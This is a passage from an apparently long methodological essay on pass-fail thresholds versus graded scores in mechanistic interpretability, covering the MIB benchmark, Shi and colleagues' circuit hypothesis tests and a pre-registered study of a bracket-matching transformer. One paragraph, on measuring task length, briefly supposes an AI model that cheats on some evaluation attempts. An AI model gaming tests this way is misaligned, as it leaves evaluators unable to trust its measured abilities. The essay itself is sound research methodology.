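Only part of this argument applies to interpretability. McShane and colleagues mainly object that significance tests check whether an effect is exactly zero, which is rarely plausible, so rejecting zero teaches researchers little. A faithfulness threshold of 0.90 is a better test because it checks whether the effect is large enough. McShane and colleagues accept some thresholds of this kind, such as a firm's rule to send a costly offer only to customers from whom it expects a profit. But the firm's threshold is based on the costs and benefits of a decision, and a researcher who picks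 0.90 because it is a round number has no such basis. McShane and colleagues also object to sorting evidence into categories, and that objection applies to both significance tests and faithfulness thresholds.

For pure research, such as comparing how two drugs work, they see no value in statistical thresholds. They would rather researchers report estimates, standard errors and intervals, and treat inconclusive results as a reason for further work. They offer no template for this because they fear researchers would follow it as mechanically as they now follow the 0.05 rule.

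The American Statistical Association did not settle the matter in 2016. In 2021, a task force appointed by its president stated that significance tests, properly used, make conclusions more rigorous, and that thresholds may be appropriate when researchers choose them in context. Patra and Jha conclude that the consensus is narrower than either camp claims: thresholds are acceptable for decisions if somebody has justified them, while continuous reporting is preferable for claims about evidence. On that view, a paper about how GPT-2 small completes a sentence should report an effect size, and a regulator who must approve or reject a system can apply a threshold.

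### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Machine learning has had its own dispute over all-or-nothing scoring. Around 2022, researchers reported "emergent abilities" that small language models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often created the jump.

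If a model must write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers sees almost no improvement and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy per digit improved steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models with a metric that gives partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother.

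Pass-fail metrics can also hide partial effects in patching experiments. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from −4.0 to −0.5, and the clean value is 4.0. The patch has closed 44% of the gap, but the model still ranks "John" above "Mary", so a metric that counts only the model's top answer would show no effect.

Later replies have limited the 2023 argument. Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergent abilities, objected that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful, so partial credit for a wrong sum measures something nobody wants. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, even with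 continuous metrics. Some abrupt changes therefore seem to be real, and graded metrics are useful partly because they can distinguish these changes from artefacts of scoring.

### A benchmark without a pass mark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, shows what continuous scoring looks like for circuits. Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that hurt. Mueller and colleagues split the measure into two scores. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the network's connections, then

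CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are graded scores with no pass mark. CPR measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the full model, so 0 is best.

Large differences in these scores are informative even without a threshold. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, methods based on attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, do much better when they select individual connections than when they select whole components. Several connection-level methods have a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.38 for a component-level version and 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits.

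Small differences are harder to interpret, because the main results table has no confidence intervals and many of the leading scores lie between 0.01 and 0.04. The table also puts the best score in bold, which turns a difference of 0.01 into a winner and a loser. A leaderboard can therefore bring back the binary verdicts that continuous scores were meant to avoid.

The winner also depends on which score readers use. In 2025 a workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark, and three teams entered eight for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team did especially well on CMD and another had the best CPR. The CPR leader scored 2.43 on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, which means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as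 the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that help, but they are a poor description of what the model does.

CMD has an odd weighting too. Mueller and colleagues compute the area with the trapezoidal rule, which gives most weight to the widest gaps between the ten circuit sizes, so circuits with at least a fifth of the connections account for about 85% of the score and those with 1% or fewer for about 1.4%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% but matched the model perfectly at every larger size would have a CMD of about 0.01. That would tie it with the best methods in the table, although a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand might find it useless.

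*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also points out that when a method correctly finds components that work against the right answer, it includes them in its circuits. This lowers faithfulness and worsens the CMD, even though Mueller and colleagues had intended CMD to reward finding such components.

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* says that the best and worst possible scores are hard to anticipate in a realistic network, and that its way of accounting for circuit size is mainly useful for relative comparisons. Its scores can show that one method finds better circuits than another on these tasks, by these measures. A circuit-model distance (CMD) of 0.03 doesn't establish that anyone understands the circuit, or that the circuit is good enough for a particular use.

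Even a relative ranking may not be stable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits a different benchmark, for tools that split a network's internal values into more interpretable features. The paper checks whether 34 graded metrics rank four variants of such a tool consistently when researchers repeat the training from different random starting points. Four metrics of how well the tool reconstructs the original values gave the same ranking every time, but several others, including some of the benchmark's standard measures, gave no consistent ranking. A score reported to two decimal places can be mostly noise, and readers can't tell unless somebody repeats the training.

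Cut-offs within a method can also cause instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that components' importance scores vary from one input to another, even when researchers compute the effects exactly. A rule that keeps some connections and drops the rest then turns small fluctuations in the scores into different circuits. That is a reason to publish the importance scores along with the final circuit.

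### How graded reporting goes wrong

A graded claim can be so loose that no result would count against it. For example, "this circuit explains most of the behaviour" is consistent with a faithfulness of 0.87 or 0.60, and with a generous choice of metric it might be consistent with 0.45. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and the word "most" makes a claim hard to falsify.

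A researcher can make a claim testable without a pass-fail threshold by registering a numerical forecast. If the researcher predicts a faithfulness of 0.80 and measures 0.55, the forecast missed by 0.25, and a rival explanation that predicted 0.60 did better. Measuring the size of the error suits explanations that can be partly right. However, a forecast doesn't commit anyone to giving up a theory after a miss of 0.25, whereas a registered threshold at least specifies in advance what would count as failure.

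An average can also hide the inputs on which an explanation fails. A mean recovery of 0.90 could come from 0.90 on every sentence, or from 1.00 on nine sentences in ten and 0 on the tenth. Because recovery can exceed 1, errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If half the sentences have a recovery of 1.30 and the other half 0.50, the mean is still 0.90, although the explanation is badly off on every sentence.

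In the MIB results, one submitted method had a CMD of 0.02 on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, which was among the best scores, but 0.57 on the same task in a Qwen model. The average, about 0.30, doesn't describe how the method did on either model. The benchmark's IIA tests also leave out examples that the model gets wrong, so a high IIA doesn't show whether the algorithm explains the model's mistakes. Those examples may be the most important ones for someone investigating a failure.

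An average effect size can hide variation across inputs and poor worst-case results, and so can a threshold on that average. Researchers can address this by reporting the spread and the results for separate groups of inputs, and by searching for the worst case. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case and found sets of heads whose removal made their circuit behave differently from the full model.

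The scale used to measure an effect also depends on scoring choices. Suppose an evaluator measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and wants to estimate the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. If the model cheats on some attempts, the estimate might be 10 hours when cheating counts as failure, 70 hours when those attempts are left out, and 270 hours when cheating counts as success. A confidence interval calculated under one of these rules wouldn't include the uncertainty about which rule to use.

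Interpretability scores depend on similar choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found this for circuits, and it is also true of IIA. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions researchers should test. In Mueller and colleagues' addition task, half the test pairs always require a new answer, and the other half require one about half the time. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 25%. With a different mix of pairs, the same intervention could score 50% or 0%, so readers can't interpret an IIA of 31% without knowing the mix.

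### Registering the scale without a bar

Supporters of graded reporting reply that researchers can register the scale without setting a pass-fail threshold, as in the plan to test the 26 IOI heads on new sentences. Such a plan can also state how many training runs to use, which groups of inputs will get separate results, and how to count awkward cases, such as a model that cheats or a sentence on which recovery exceeds 1. Without a threshold, two teams that follow the plan and measure 0.89 and 0.92 don't have to report opposite findings.

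A pre-registered scale can still be a bad one. If a team registered only a rule that counts cheating as success, it could follow its plan perfectly and still exaggerate what the model can do without cheating. A better plan would specify one main scoring rule and commit the team to also publishing the results under the reasonable alternatives, because readers need to know if the estimate is 10, 70 or 270 hours depending on the rule.

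## Six published circuits under pass-fail tests and graded comparisons

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi, Nicolas Beltran-Velez, Achille Nazaret and colleagues put six circuits from earlier research through three strict pass-fail tests, then compared circuits with random parts of the same networks. The four circuits that researchers had found in trained networks passed only three of their twelve strict tests. But all four did better than random circuits, and Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits are far from random but fall short of the ideal.

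One of the four is Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Another circuit in GPT-2 small handles a greater-than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The version tested is simpler than the one originally published. The induction circuit, from a two-layer toy transformer, continues a repeated sequence, so that "ley" follows "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit, from a four-layer toy transformer, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

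The other two circuits are synthetic. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence.

Shi and colleagues treat a circuit as a set of edges, which are connections between attention heads and other components. They run a circuit alone by ablating all the other edges, and knock it out by ablating its own edges. They replace the ablated values with zeros for the induction circuit, and with values from a corrupted prompt for the other three circuits from trained networks.

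### Three strict tests

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the researcher keeps unless the data would be too surprising if the claim were true. Shi and colleagues reject a null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model do the task equally well. For each input, the researcher notes which of them has the higher score. The circuit's win rate is the share of inputs on which it beats the model, and the null hypothesis is

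|true win rate − 0.5| < 0.1

A circuit with a true win rate between 40% and 60% therefore counts as equivalent to the model. The test statistic is the distance between the observed win rate and 50%. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large, in either direction, if the true win rate were 60%, the top of that range.

A win rate ignores the size of each win. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass. A circuit can also fail by outscoring the model too often, since a win rate of 90% is as far from 50% as a win rate of 10%.

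The independence test knocks out the circuit and compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's. If the circuit alone performs the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent, which is the null hypothesis. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures both linear and nonlinear dependence. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the full model's scores among the inputs many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a higher HSIC than the real data.

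For minimality, the researcher looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need. The effect of an edge e is

δ(e) = average of |circuit's score − circuit's score without e|

The difficulty is deciding how small an effect must be before the edge counts as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues solve this by manufacturing edges that they assume are useless. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change in score. They did this 10,000 times for each of the GPT-2 small circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others. The null hypothesis for an edge is that it has a bigger effect than more than 90% of such added edges:

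P(δ(e) > δ(added edge)) > 0.9

The circuit fails if the researcher rejects this hypothesis for even one edge. Because a circuit has many edges, each test uses a significance level of 0.05 divided by the number of edges tested.

Shi and colleagues present this as a principled alternative to the arbitrary importance cut-offs in automated circuit-finding methods. It ties the cut-off to something measurable, but the researcher still has to choose the 0.9.

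### Same verdict, different circuits

The caption of the results table in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis. That can't be right, because induction has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669. The text counts a retained null hypothesis as a pass, and so does this table:

| Circuit | Equivalence (win rate) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
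|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: reverse | pass (identical scores) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Synthetic: proportion | pass (identical scores) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | pass, but see below |
| Mary and John | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail (below 0.001) | fail |

Two of these passes, those of the synthetic circuits, were assigned by design rather than by running the equivalence test. These circuits score exactly the same as their models on every input, so their win rate is 0%, and under a literal reading of the test even a perfect copy of the model would fail. Shi and colleagues note that the test can't handle this case and count the circuits as equivalent. The synthetic circuits' success supports the independence and minimality tests, but it doesn't show that the equivalence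 test can identify a good circuit.

The docstring circuit passes only the minimality test, and that pass is doubtful. The main text describes the circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the useless edges.

The Mary and John circuit fails all three tests, although Wang and colleagues had reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. These results are compatible because a circuit that falls even slightly short on most sentences loses most of the comparisons. The two teams also filled in the missing parts of the network differently, so they didn't measure exactly the same thing.

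The greater-than circuit fails the same three tests as the Mary and John circuit, but a graded measurement shows a difference between them. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with those with the smallest effects, and tracked faithfulness as the circuit shrank. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges without losing faithfulness, but only about 20% of the Mary and John circuit's, which is therefore much closer to minimal. The Mary and John circuit's faithfulness also went up and down instead of falling steadily, perhaps because the circuit includes heads that make the right answer less likely.

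Testing edges one at a time can mislead when edges have opposing effects like these. Suppose one edge raises the logit difference by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5. Removing either changes the score, so both look necessary, but removing both changes nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which develops methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees, therefore distinguishes several kinds of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, though it might still work with several removed together. It is subset-minimal if removing any set of components, large or small, breaks it. A subset-minimal circuit still may not be the smallest in the network, which is the requirement for cardinal minimality, the strongest kind.

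A network may not have a single best circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) objects that evaluations which reward small circuits assume that compression leads towards one essential core. The strict tests are open to a similar objection. If a network contains two separate circuits that can each do the task, knocking out one leaves the other working, so an accurate description of either would fail the independence test. This is a plausible concern for the Mary and John task, where Wang and colleagues found Backup Name Movers, which take over when other heads stop working.

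### A weak test favours the circuit

In all three strict tests, a circuit passes when the researcher fails to reject the null hypothesis. With too little data, the researcher will rarely reject it, so a small experiment makes a pass more likely.

Suppose a circuit truly beats the model on 65% of inputs, which puts it outside the tolerated range. With 20 inputs, the researcher can reject equivalence only if the circuit wins at least 17 times or at most 3 times, since even 16 wins give a p-value of 0.051. The circuit will reach one of those extremes about 4% of the time, so it will pass about 96% of the time. With 2,000 inputs, about 1,237 wins are enough to reject equivalence, and the same circuit will fail more than 99% of the time.

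The Mary and John circuit, one of the real circuits, could likewise have passed a small test. Its win rate was 24%. If that is its true rate, a researcher with 20 inputs would have rejected equivalence only about a quarter of the time, compared with about 96% of the time with 100 inputs.

The failures are therefore more trustworthy than the passes. Win rates of 3% to 24% led to rejection even under a rule that favors the circuit when the evidence is unclear. Induction's pass on independence is less secure because its data consist of 40 text sequences, which is a small sample for detecting dependence if each sequence counts as one data point. An ordinary correlation test with 40 points would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. HSIC is a different measure, but it also needs enough data to detect dependence.

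The effect sizes are also inconclusive. To three decimal places, HSIC was 0.001 for induction, which passed, and for docstring and the Mary and John circuit, which both failed. It was 0.000 for greater-than, which failed most clearly. The tasks use different scores, so these values aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the circuit that passed left less dependence than the others. Induction was also the only one of the four tested with zeros as the replacement values, which may have affected its result.

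Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the desired outcome in the equivalence and independence tests is to retain the null hypothesis. They also acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real departure from it, so they don't know the power of either test.

In the minimality test, correcting for the number of edges tested also favours the circuit, because it makes an unnecessary edge harder to detect, but the difference here is small. With 1,000 added edges for comparison, a single test would mark an edge as unnecessary if its effect was larger than those of at most about 88% of the added edges. In a circuit with 100 edges, the correction would lower this limit to about 87%.

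A researcher could instead reverse the test, so that the null hypothesis is that the true win rate lies outside the range from 40% to 60%. The circuit would then count as equivalent only if the data ruled this out. With 20 inputs, no circuit could pass, because ruling out a win rate of 60% or more requires 7 or fewer wins, and ruling out 40% or less requires at least 13. With 2,000 inputs, a circuit with a true win rate of 50% would pass almost every time, and one with 65% would almost never pass. Both versions use the same tolerance, but only the reversed test gives a researcher who wants the circuit to pass a reason to collect more data.

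### Random circuits of different sizes

Shi and colleagues also devised two flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. For the sufficiency test, they draw 100 random circuits from the network by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reaches a chosen size. They then count how many are less faithful than the candidate. Faithfulness here is the average squared gap between a circuit's score and the full model's. The null hypothesis is

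P(candidate is more faithful than a random circuit) < 0.9

The candidate passes if it beats at least 96 of the 100 random circuits, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Because the sample is small, a circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits would pass only about 44% of the time.

The researcher can make the test harder by using larger random circuits. A small random circuit will probably miss edges that the task needs. A large one is more likely to contain the whole candidate circuit, in which case it should be about as faithful. The size at which the candidate loses its advantage therefore gives a graded result. The Mary and John and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits 90% of the full model's size. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits 30% of the full model's size.

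These percentages don't mean that the GPT-2 small circuits are better, because a random circuit of a given size may be much less likely to contain the whole candidate in one network than in another. Shi and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability that a random circuit contains the candidate. If the candidate is what performs the task, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate only about as often as it contains the candidate, and the two sets of curves did roughly mirror each other. The induction and docstring circuits looked alike on faithfulness alone but differed in how often random circuits contained them, which a pass at one chosen size would not have shown. Shi and colleagues infer from this difference that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

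A graded comparison like this depends on the reference distribution, the population from which the researcher draws the random circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, calls on researchers to test every explanation against an explicit alternative, such as a network with random weights. It describes Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing version of its proposal. Random circuits are easy to produce, but they may also be easy to outperform.

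Part of the problem is that researchers search for the candidate circuit but draw the circuits they compare it with at random. Suppose a researcher draws 50 random circuits, keeps the most faithful, and compares it with 100 new random circuits of the same size. It will be more faithful than at least 96 of them about 87% of the time, even though it is only the best of 50 random draws. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out that automated methods often scan many candidates and adapt their hypotheses along the way, which is when such selection matters most.

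*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by repeating the search. Its null hypothesis is that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. The test reruns the whole selection procedure under that assumption and checks whether the real result is still unusual. The paper contrasts this test with those of Shi and colleagues and warns that rejecting its own null hypothesis does not establish that a set of components is minimal or unique.

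Other work suggests that random baselines are easy to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied how circuits vary with the inputs used to find them. All six of its statistical tests involving random baselines were significant after correction for multiple testing, but none of its 20 tests of circuit quality were. A test that nearly every circuit passes can identify a worthless circuit, but it can't help a researcher choose between two decent ones.

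The faithfulness score used in the comparison can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits reference circuits to make rivals of equal size, then checks whether the more faithful circuit also better reproduces the model's behaviour on held-out data. In some cases the worse circuit scored higher, and in a few an altered circuit scored above the known mechanism. This happened even when the validation and held-out tests used the same kind of intervention. A candidate could therefore beat 96 random circuits on faithfulness without being better than all 96 at reproducing the behaviour.

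Matching the random circuits for size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two reasonable analyses of a behaviour lead to different claims about the circuit. Across all circuit sizes, discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, with 73% of pairs disagreeing compared with 68%. But random sets of 1,000 edges or more touched all 156 of the network's components, so they could produce only one claim and never disagreed. When the comparison held circuit size fixed, discovered circuits looked more stable, with 27% of pairs disagreeing compared with 42% for random ones.

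### When removing everything does less damage

The second flexible test, partial necessity, uses knock-outs. The researcher removes the candidate circuit, measures how far the remaining network's scores move from the full model's, and does the same for 100 random circuits. The null hypothesis is

P(removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit) ≤ 0.9

Shi and colleagues first drew random circuits of the candidate's size from the rest of the network, so none contained any of the candidate's edges. All four circuits from trained networks passed. They then drew the random circuits from the whole network. The induction, greater-than, and Mary and John circuits passed again, but the docstring circuit failed, perhaps because the random circuits now included some of its important edges.

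Both comparisons are reasonable, but a pass means something different in each. If the random circuits all come from outside the candidate circuit, a pass means that the candidate's edges matter more than the others. It means that removing the candidate is worse than removing a typical piece of that size if the random circuits come from the whole network. A team that tried both and reported only the first could truthfully write that the docstring circuit was partially necessary. Shi and colleagues warn that people could misuse their tests through p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Pre-registering the 0.9 threshold wouldn't prevent this unless the team also registered how it would draw the random circuits.

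Next, they made the random circuits larger, up to the whole model. Surprisingly, for the greater-than task and the Mary and John task, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit.

This can happen because the test measures damage as distance from the original score. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by a logit difference of 3.5. If every internal value comes from a prompt with unrelated names, the difference drops to about 0, so the damage before squaring is about 3.5. If the researcher knocks out only the circuit, the rest of the network still processes the real sentence. If those remaining parts favour "John" by 1.0, the damage is 4.5. A preference for the wrong name therefore registers as more damage than no preference.

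Shi and colleagues suggest that every edge in the circuit might be essential, so removing a random circuit that contains any of them would do similar damage. That might explain why the damage stops growing, but not why it would shrink when the whole model is removed. Their finding that both circuits contain nonessential edges also counts against this explanation.

The pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt. The candidate's damage then looked steadily less exceptional as the random circuits grew, as expected. They conclude that knock-outs alone can't establish a circuit's quality, particularly with corrupted prompts, because artefacts of the prompts affect the result. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites these tests as evidence that validation choices can change the claims researchers make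 about circuits.

Knock-outs can also fail to separate good circuits from bad ones. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares several methods of finding the circuit behind a model's answer to a particular question. The circuits differed in faithfulness, but the networks that remained after each was removed scored about equally low. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, these remaining networks scored around 0.1 to 0.2, and so did randomly constructed circuits. The paper takes the low scores as support for the necessity of its circuits. But knocking out the circuits from every method produced low scores, so a low score can't be strong evidence for one circuit over another.

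## Where a threshold comes from and whether the test could have failed

Shi and colleagues accepted a win rate between 40% and 60% and required each circuit to beat 90% of random circuits. Both thresholds are reasonable, but neither is derived from anything about GPT-2 small. A researcher can record a threshold before the experiment and keep to it, but a pass still means little if the threshold has no basis or if a wrong explanation would also have passed.

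### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to choose a threshold is to follow convention. Researchers use 0.05 for p-values and 0.90 for faithfulness largely because other people do. When everyone uses the same threshold, a team can't pick one that suits its own result, and readers can compare studies. But passing a conventional threshold supports only the claim that a circuit did as well as the circuits people usually call good.

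A researcher can also measure how much a result varies when nothing relevant has changed, and set the threshold above this noise floor. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, a study of language-model agents that solve maths problems in stages. They re-ran eight conditions from scratch, and in the worst case the outcome changed on 4 of 120 problems. Their plan had assumed a change of one or two problems, based on earlier jobs. An early version of one of their rules had tolerated a drop of only 0.7 to 3 problems, so an ordinary rerun could have triggered it. A result above the noise floor is probably not just variation between runs, though it may be too small to matter.

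A random baseline, such as Shi and colleagues' random circuits, sets the threshold according to how meaningless candidates score. A pass shows only that a circuit scores better than that kind of candidate.

In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) starts from the smallest effect a researcher would consider worthwhile, called the smallest effect size of interest. The researcher can claim a meaningful effect if the data rule out anything smaller, or claim that no meaningful effect exists if the data rule out effects of that size or larger. A test against zero supports neither claim. According to the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, most things in large sets of social data correlate slightly with most other things, so some researchers test against a correlation of 0.1 rather than zero. Something similar is probably true inside a neural network, where removing almost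 any component changes the output a little.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because, as Lakens points out, most psychological theories don't specify which effects are too small to count. For researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a number, he suggests the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. That is about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 people in each group, and 0.2 with 429. This is a sensible stopgap when every participant costs money, but an interpretability researcher can often run thousands of extra prompts for very little money. A threshold set this way would shrink towards zero as the researcher added prompts, until effects too small to matter passed the test again.

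When somebody has to act on a result, the costs of the two possible mistakes can determine the threshold. Suppose correct circuits score 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.60, both with a normal spread and a standard deviation of 0.10, and half of all candidates are correct. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

0.75 + (0.10² / 0.30) × ln(cost of accepting a wrong circuit / cost of rejecting a correct one)

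| Which mistake costs more | Best threshold | Correct circuits rejected | Wrong circuits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a correct circuit, 20 times | 0.65 | 0.6% | 31% |
| Neither | 0.75 | 7% | 7% |
| Accepting a wrong circuit, 20 times | 0.85 | 31% | 0.6% |

An engineer looking for leads might use the first row, and a hospital might use the last. To do this with real circuits, a researcher would need many examples already known to be correct or wrong. Researchers have some of these from compiled networks but hardly any from trained language models.

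### Four thresholds for one small network

In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds for claiming to have fully explained a network. McCann describes the thresholds as pre-registered and refers to an earlier position piece for the plan.

The network is a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that reads sequences of three kinds of brackets. At every position it must identify the current bracket, count the brackets still open, and determine whether the sequence has broken the rules so far. Each threshold applies to a comparison between the network and a reference model that is supposed to embody the explanation. McCann first applied the thresholds to one network, then to four others trained from different random starting points.

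| Bar | What it compares | Threshold | First network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | output probabilities | difference below 0.0001 | 0.000174 (missed) | 0.000024 to 0.00019 (three of four passed) |
| Parametric | weights, after matching equivalent arrangements | mean squared difference below 0.001 | 0 (passed) | 0.26 to 0.30 (all failed) |
| Causal | predicted and measured effects of patching | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 (passed) | 0.52 to 0.69 (all failed) |
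| Predictive | predicted and measured losses after ablation | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 (passed) | same measurement as the causal bar |

McCann justifies the behavioural threshold as a noise floor, below which doubling the test data should reveal no new disagreements. The parametric threshold corresponds to roughly 1% of a typical weight. For the other two thresholds, McCann explains what a correlation above 0.99 would mean but not why the threshold is 0.99 instead of 0.95. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so predictions that were all ten times too small could still have a correlation of 1.

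The first network passed three bars out of four, but McCann warns that these passes are trivial. The original plan was to write the algorithm as a program and compile it into a reference model with Tracr, which Shi and colleagues used for their synthetic circuits. Tracr wasn't available on the offline computers, and McCann also argued that a compiled program contains whatever its author wrote, which may not be what the network does. So the trained network itself became the reference model, with labels attached to its parts. A parametric bar should detect a mismatch between the author's program and the network, but this one compared a set of weights with itself and found a difference of 0.

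For the behavioural threshold, McCann compared the network's outputs with the correct answers. Comparing the network with itself would have made this threshold trivial too. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Passing requires a typical probability of about 99.990%, and the network's was 99.983%, so its divergence was 1.74 times the limit. Most of the excess came from counting open brackets, because the network sometimes splits its probability between two neighbouring counts.

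McCann reported this as a near-miss and did not change the threshold. It was the only threshold the first network could realistically have missed. It measured how well the network does its task, so the score would have been the same even if every label on the network's parts had been wrong.

The original plan also had the opposite flaw. Its training penalty would have kept the average error near 0.001, ten times the behavioural limit, so a network trained according to plan could hardly have passed. McCann replaced the penalty and calls this the project's one deviation from the position piece. But the paper also describes dropping the compiled reference model, replacing the method of prediction, and testing on 10 million samples instead of 100 million.

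To check that the thresholds could catch a wrong network, McCann built a decoy that couldn't tell a count of 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and so on. On 100,000 samples, the decoy scored 0.226 on the behavioural test, compared with 0.000232 for the real network. This check is useful, and few studies include one. But the registered threshold was 0.0001, and a threshold of 0.1 would have caught the same decoy. A researcher would need decoys with much subtler faults to find out whether 0.0001 is any better than 0.1.

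### A prediction that could not be wrong

To meet the causal bar, a researcher must be able to predict the effect of replacing a component's output with its average. The measured effect is L(m) − L(a), where L is the network's loss, m is the component's average output, and a is its normal output.

The plan specified attribution patching as the method of prediction. It takes the slope of the loss at the normal output and extends it in a straight line:

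predicted effect = L′(a) × (m − a)

Training stops near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is close to zero, so this prediction is mostly noise. Its correlations with the measured effects in the five networks were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, all far below 0.99.

McCann replaced attribution patching with integrated gradients, which adds up the slope at every point between the two outputs:

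predicted effect = ∫ L′(x) dx from a to m = L(m) − L(a)

Integrated gradients predicts the effect of replacing an output by multiplying the average slope of the loss between the old and new outputs by the distance between them. For any smooth function, this product equals the measured effect, so the prediction would match the measurement whatever the network was doing. McCann calls the result a "tautological pass". Suppose the loss is L(x) = x², the normal output is 0 and the average output is 3. Replacing the normal output with the average raises the loss by 9. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at the normal output, which is 0, by the distance of 3 and predicts no effect. Integrated gradients uses the average slope, which is 3, and predicts 3 × 3 = 9.

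The only possible error is numerical, because a computer has to approximate the integral in a finite number of steps. With 32 steps, the small network scored 0.9996. The same calculation gave 0.98 on a version of Pythia-70m, a public language model with about 70 million parameters. A 0.99 threshold would have rejected the Pythia result because of approximation error, even though it would have passed any explanation on the small network.

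Attribution patching was a poor method, and McCann had good reason to stop using it, but the change also turned a failed test into a pass. Under the registered method, the first network scored −0.22 on the causal test.

Neither method used the labels, so neither could test the explanation. A test that could have failed would check a prediction based on a label. For example, one attention head is labeled as counting open brackets. If that is right, removing the head should ruin the network's count but leave it able to name the current bracket.

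Passing a pre-registered threshold supports a claim only to the extent that the test was likely to fail if the claim were false. Here the explanation scored 0.9996 against a threshold of 0.99, but a wrong explanation would have scored the same, so the pass should not change how confident readers are in the explanation.

The comparisons with other networks could fail, and most did. McCann aligned each of the four other networks with the first and used the first network's component effects to predict theirs. The correlations were 0.69, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.52. Each is based on only ten components, so a standard 95% interval around 0.69 would run from about 0.11 to 0.92. That interval excludes 0.99 but is too wide to show which network most resembles the first. McCann calculated the causal and predictive tests in the same way, so their results were identical and their two failures count as one.

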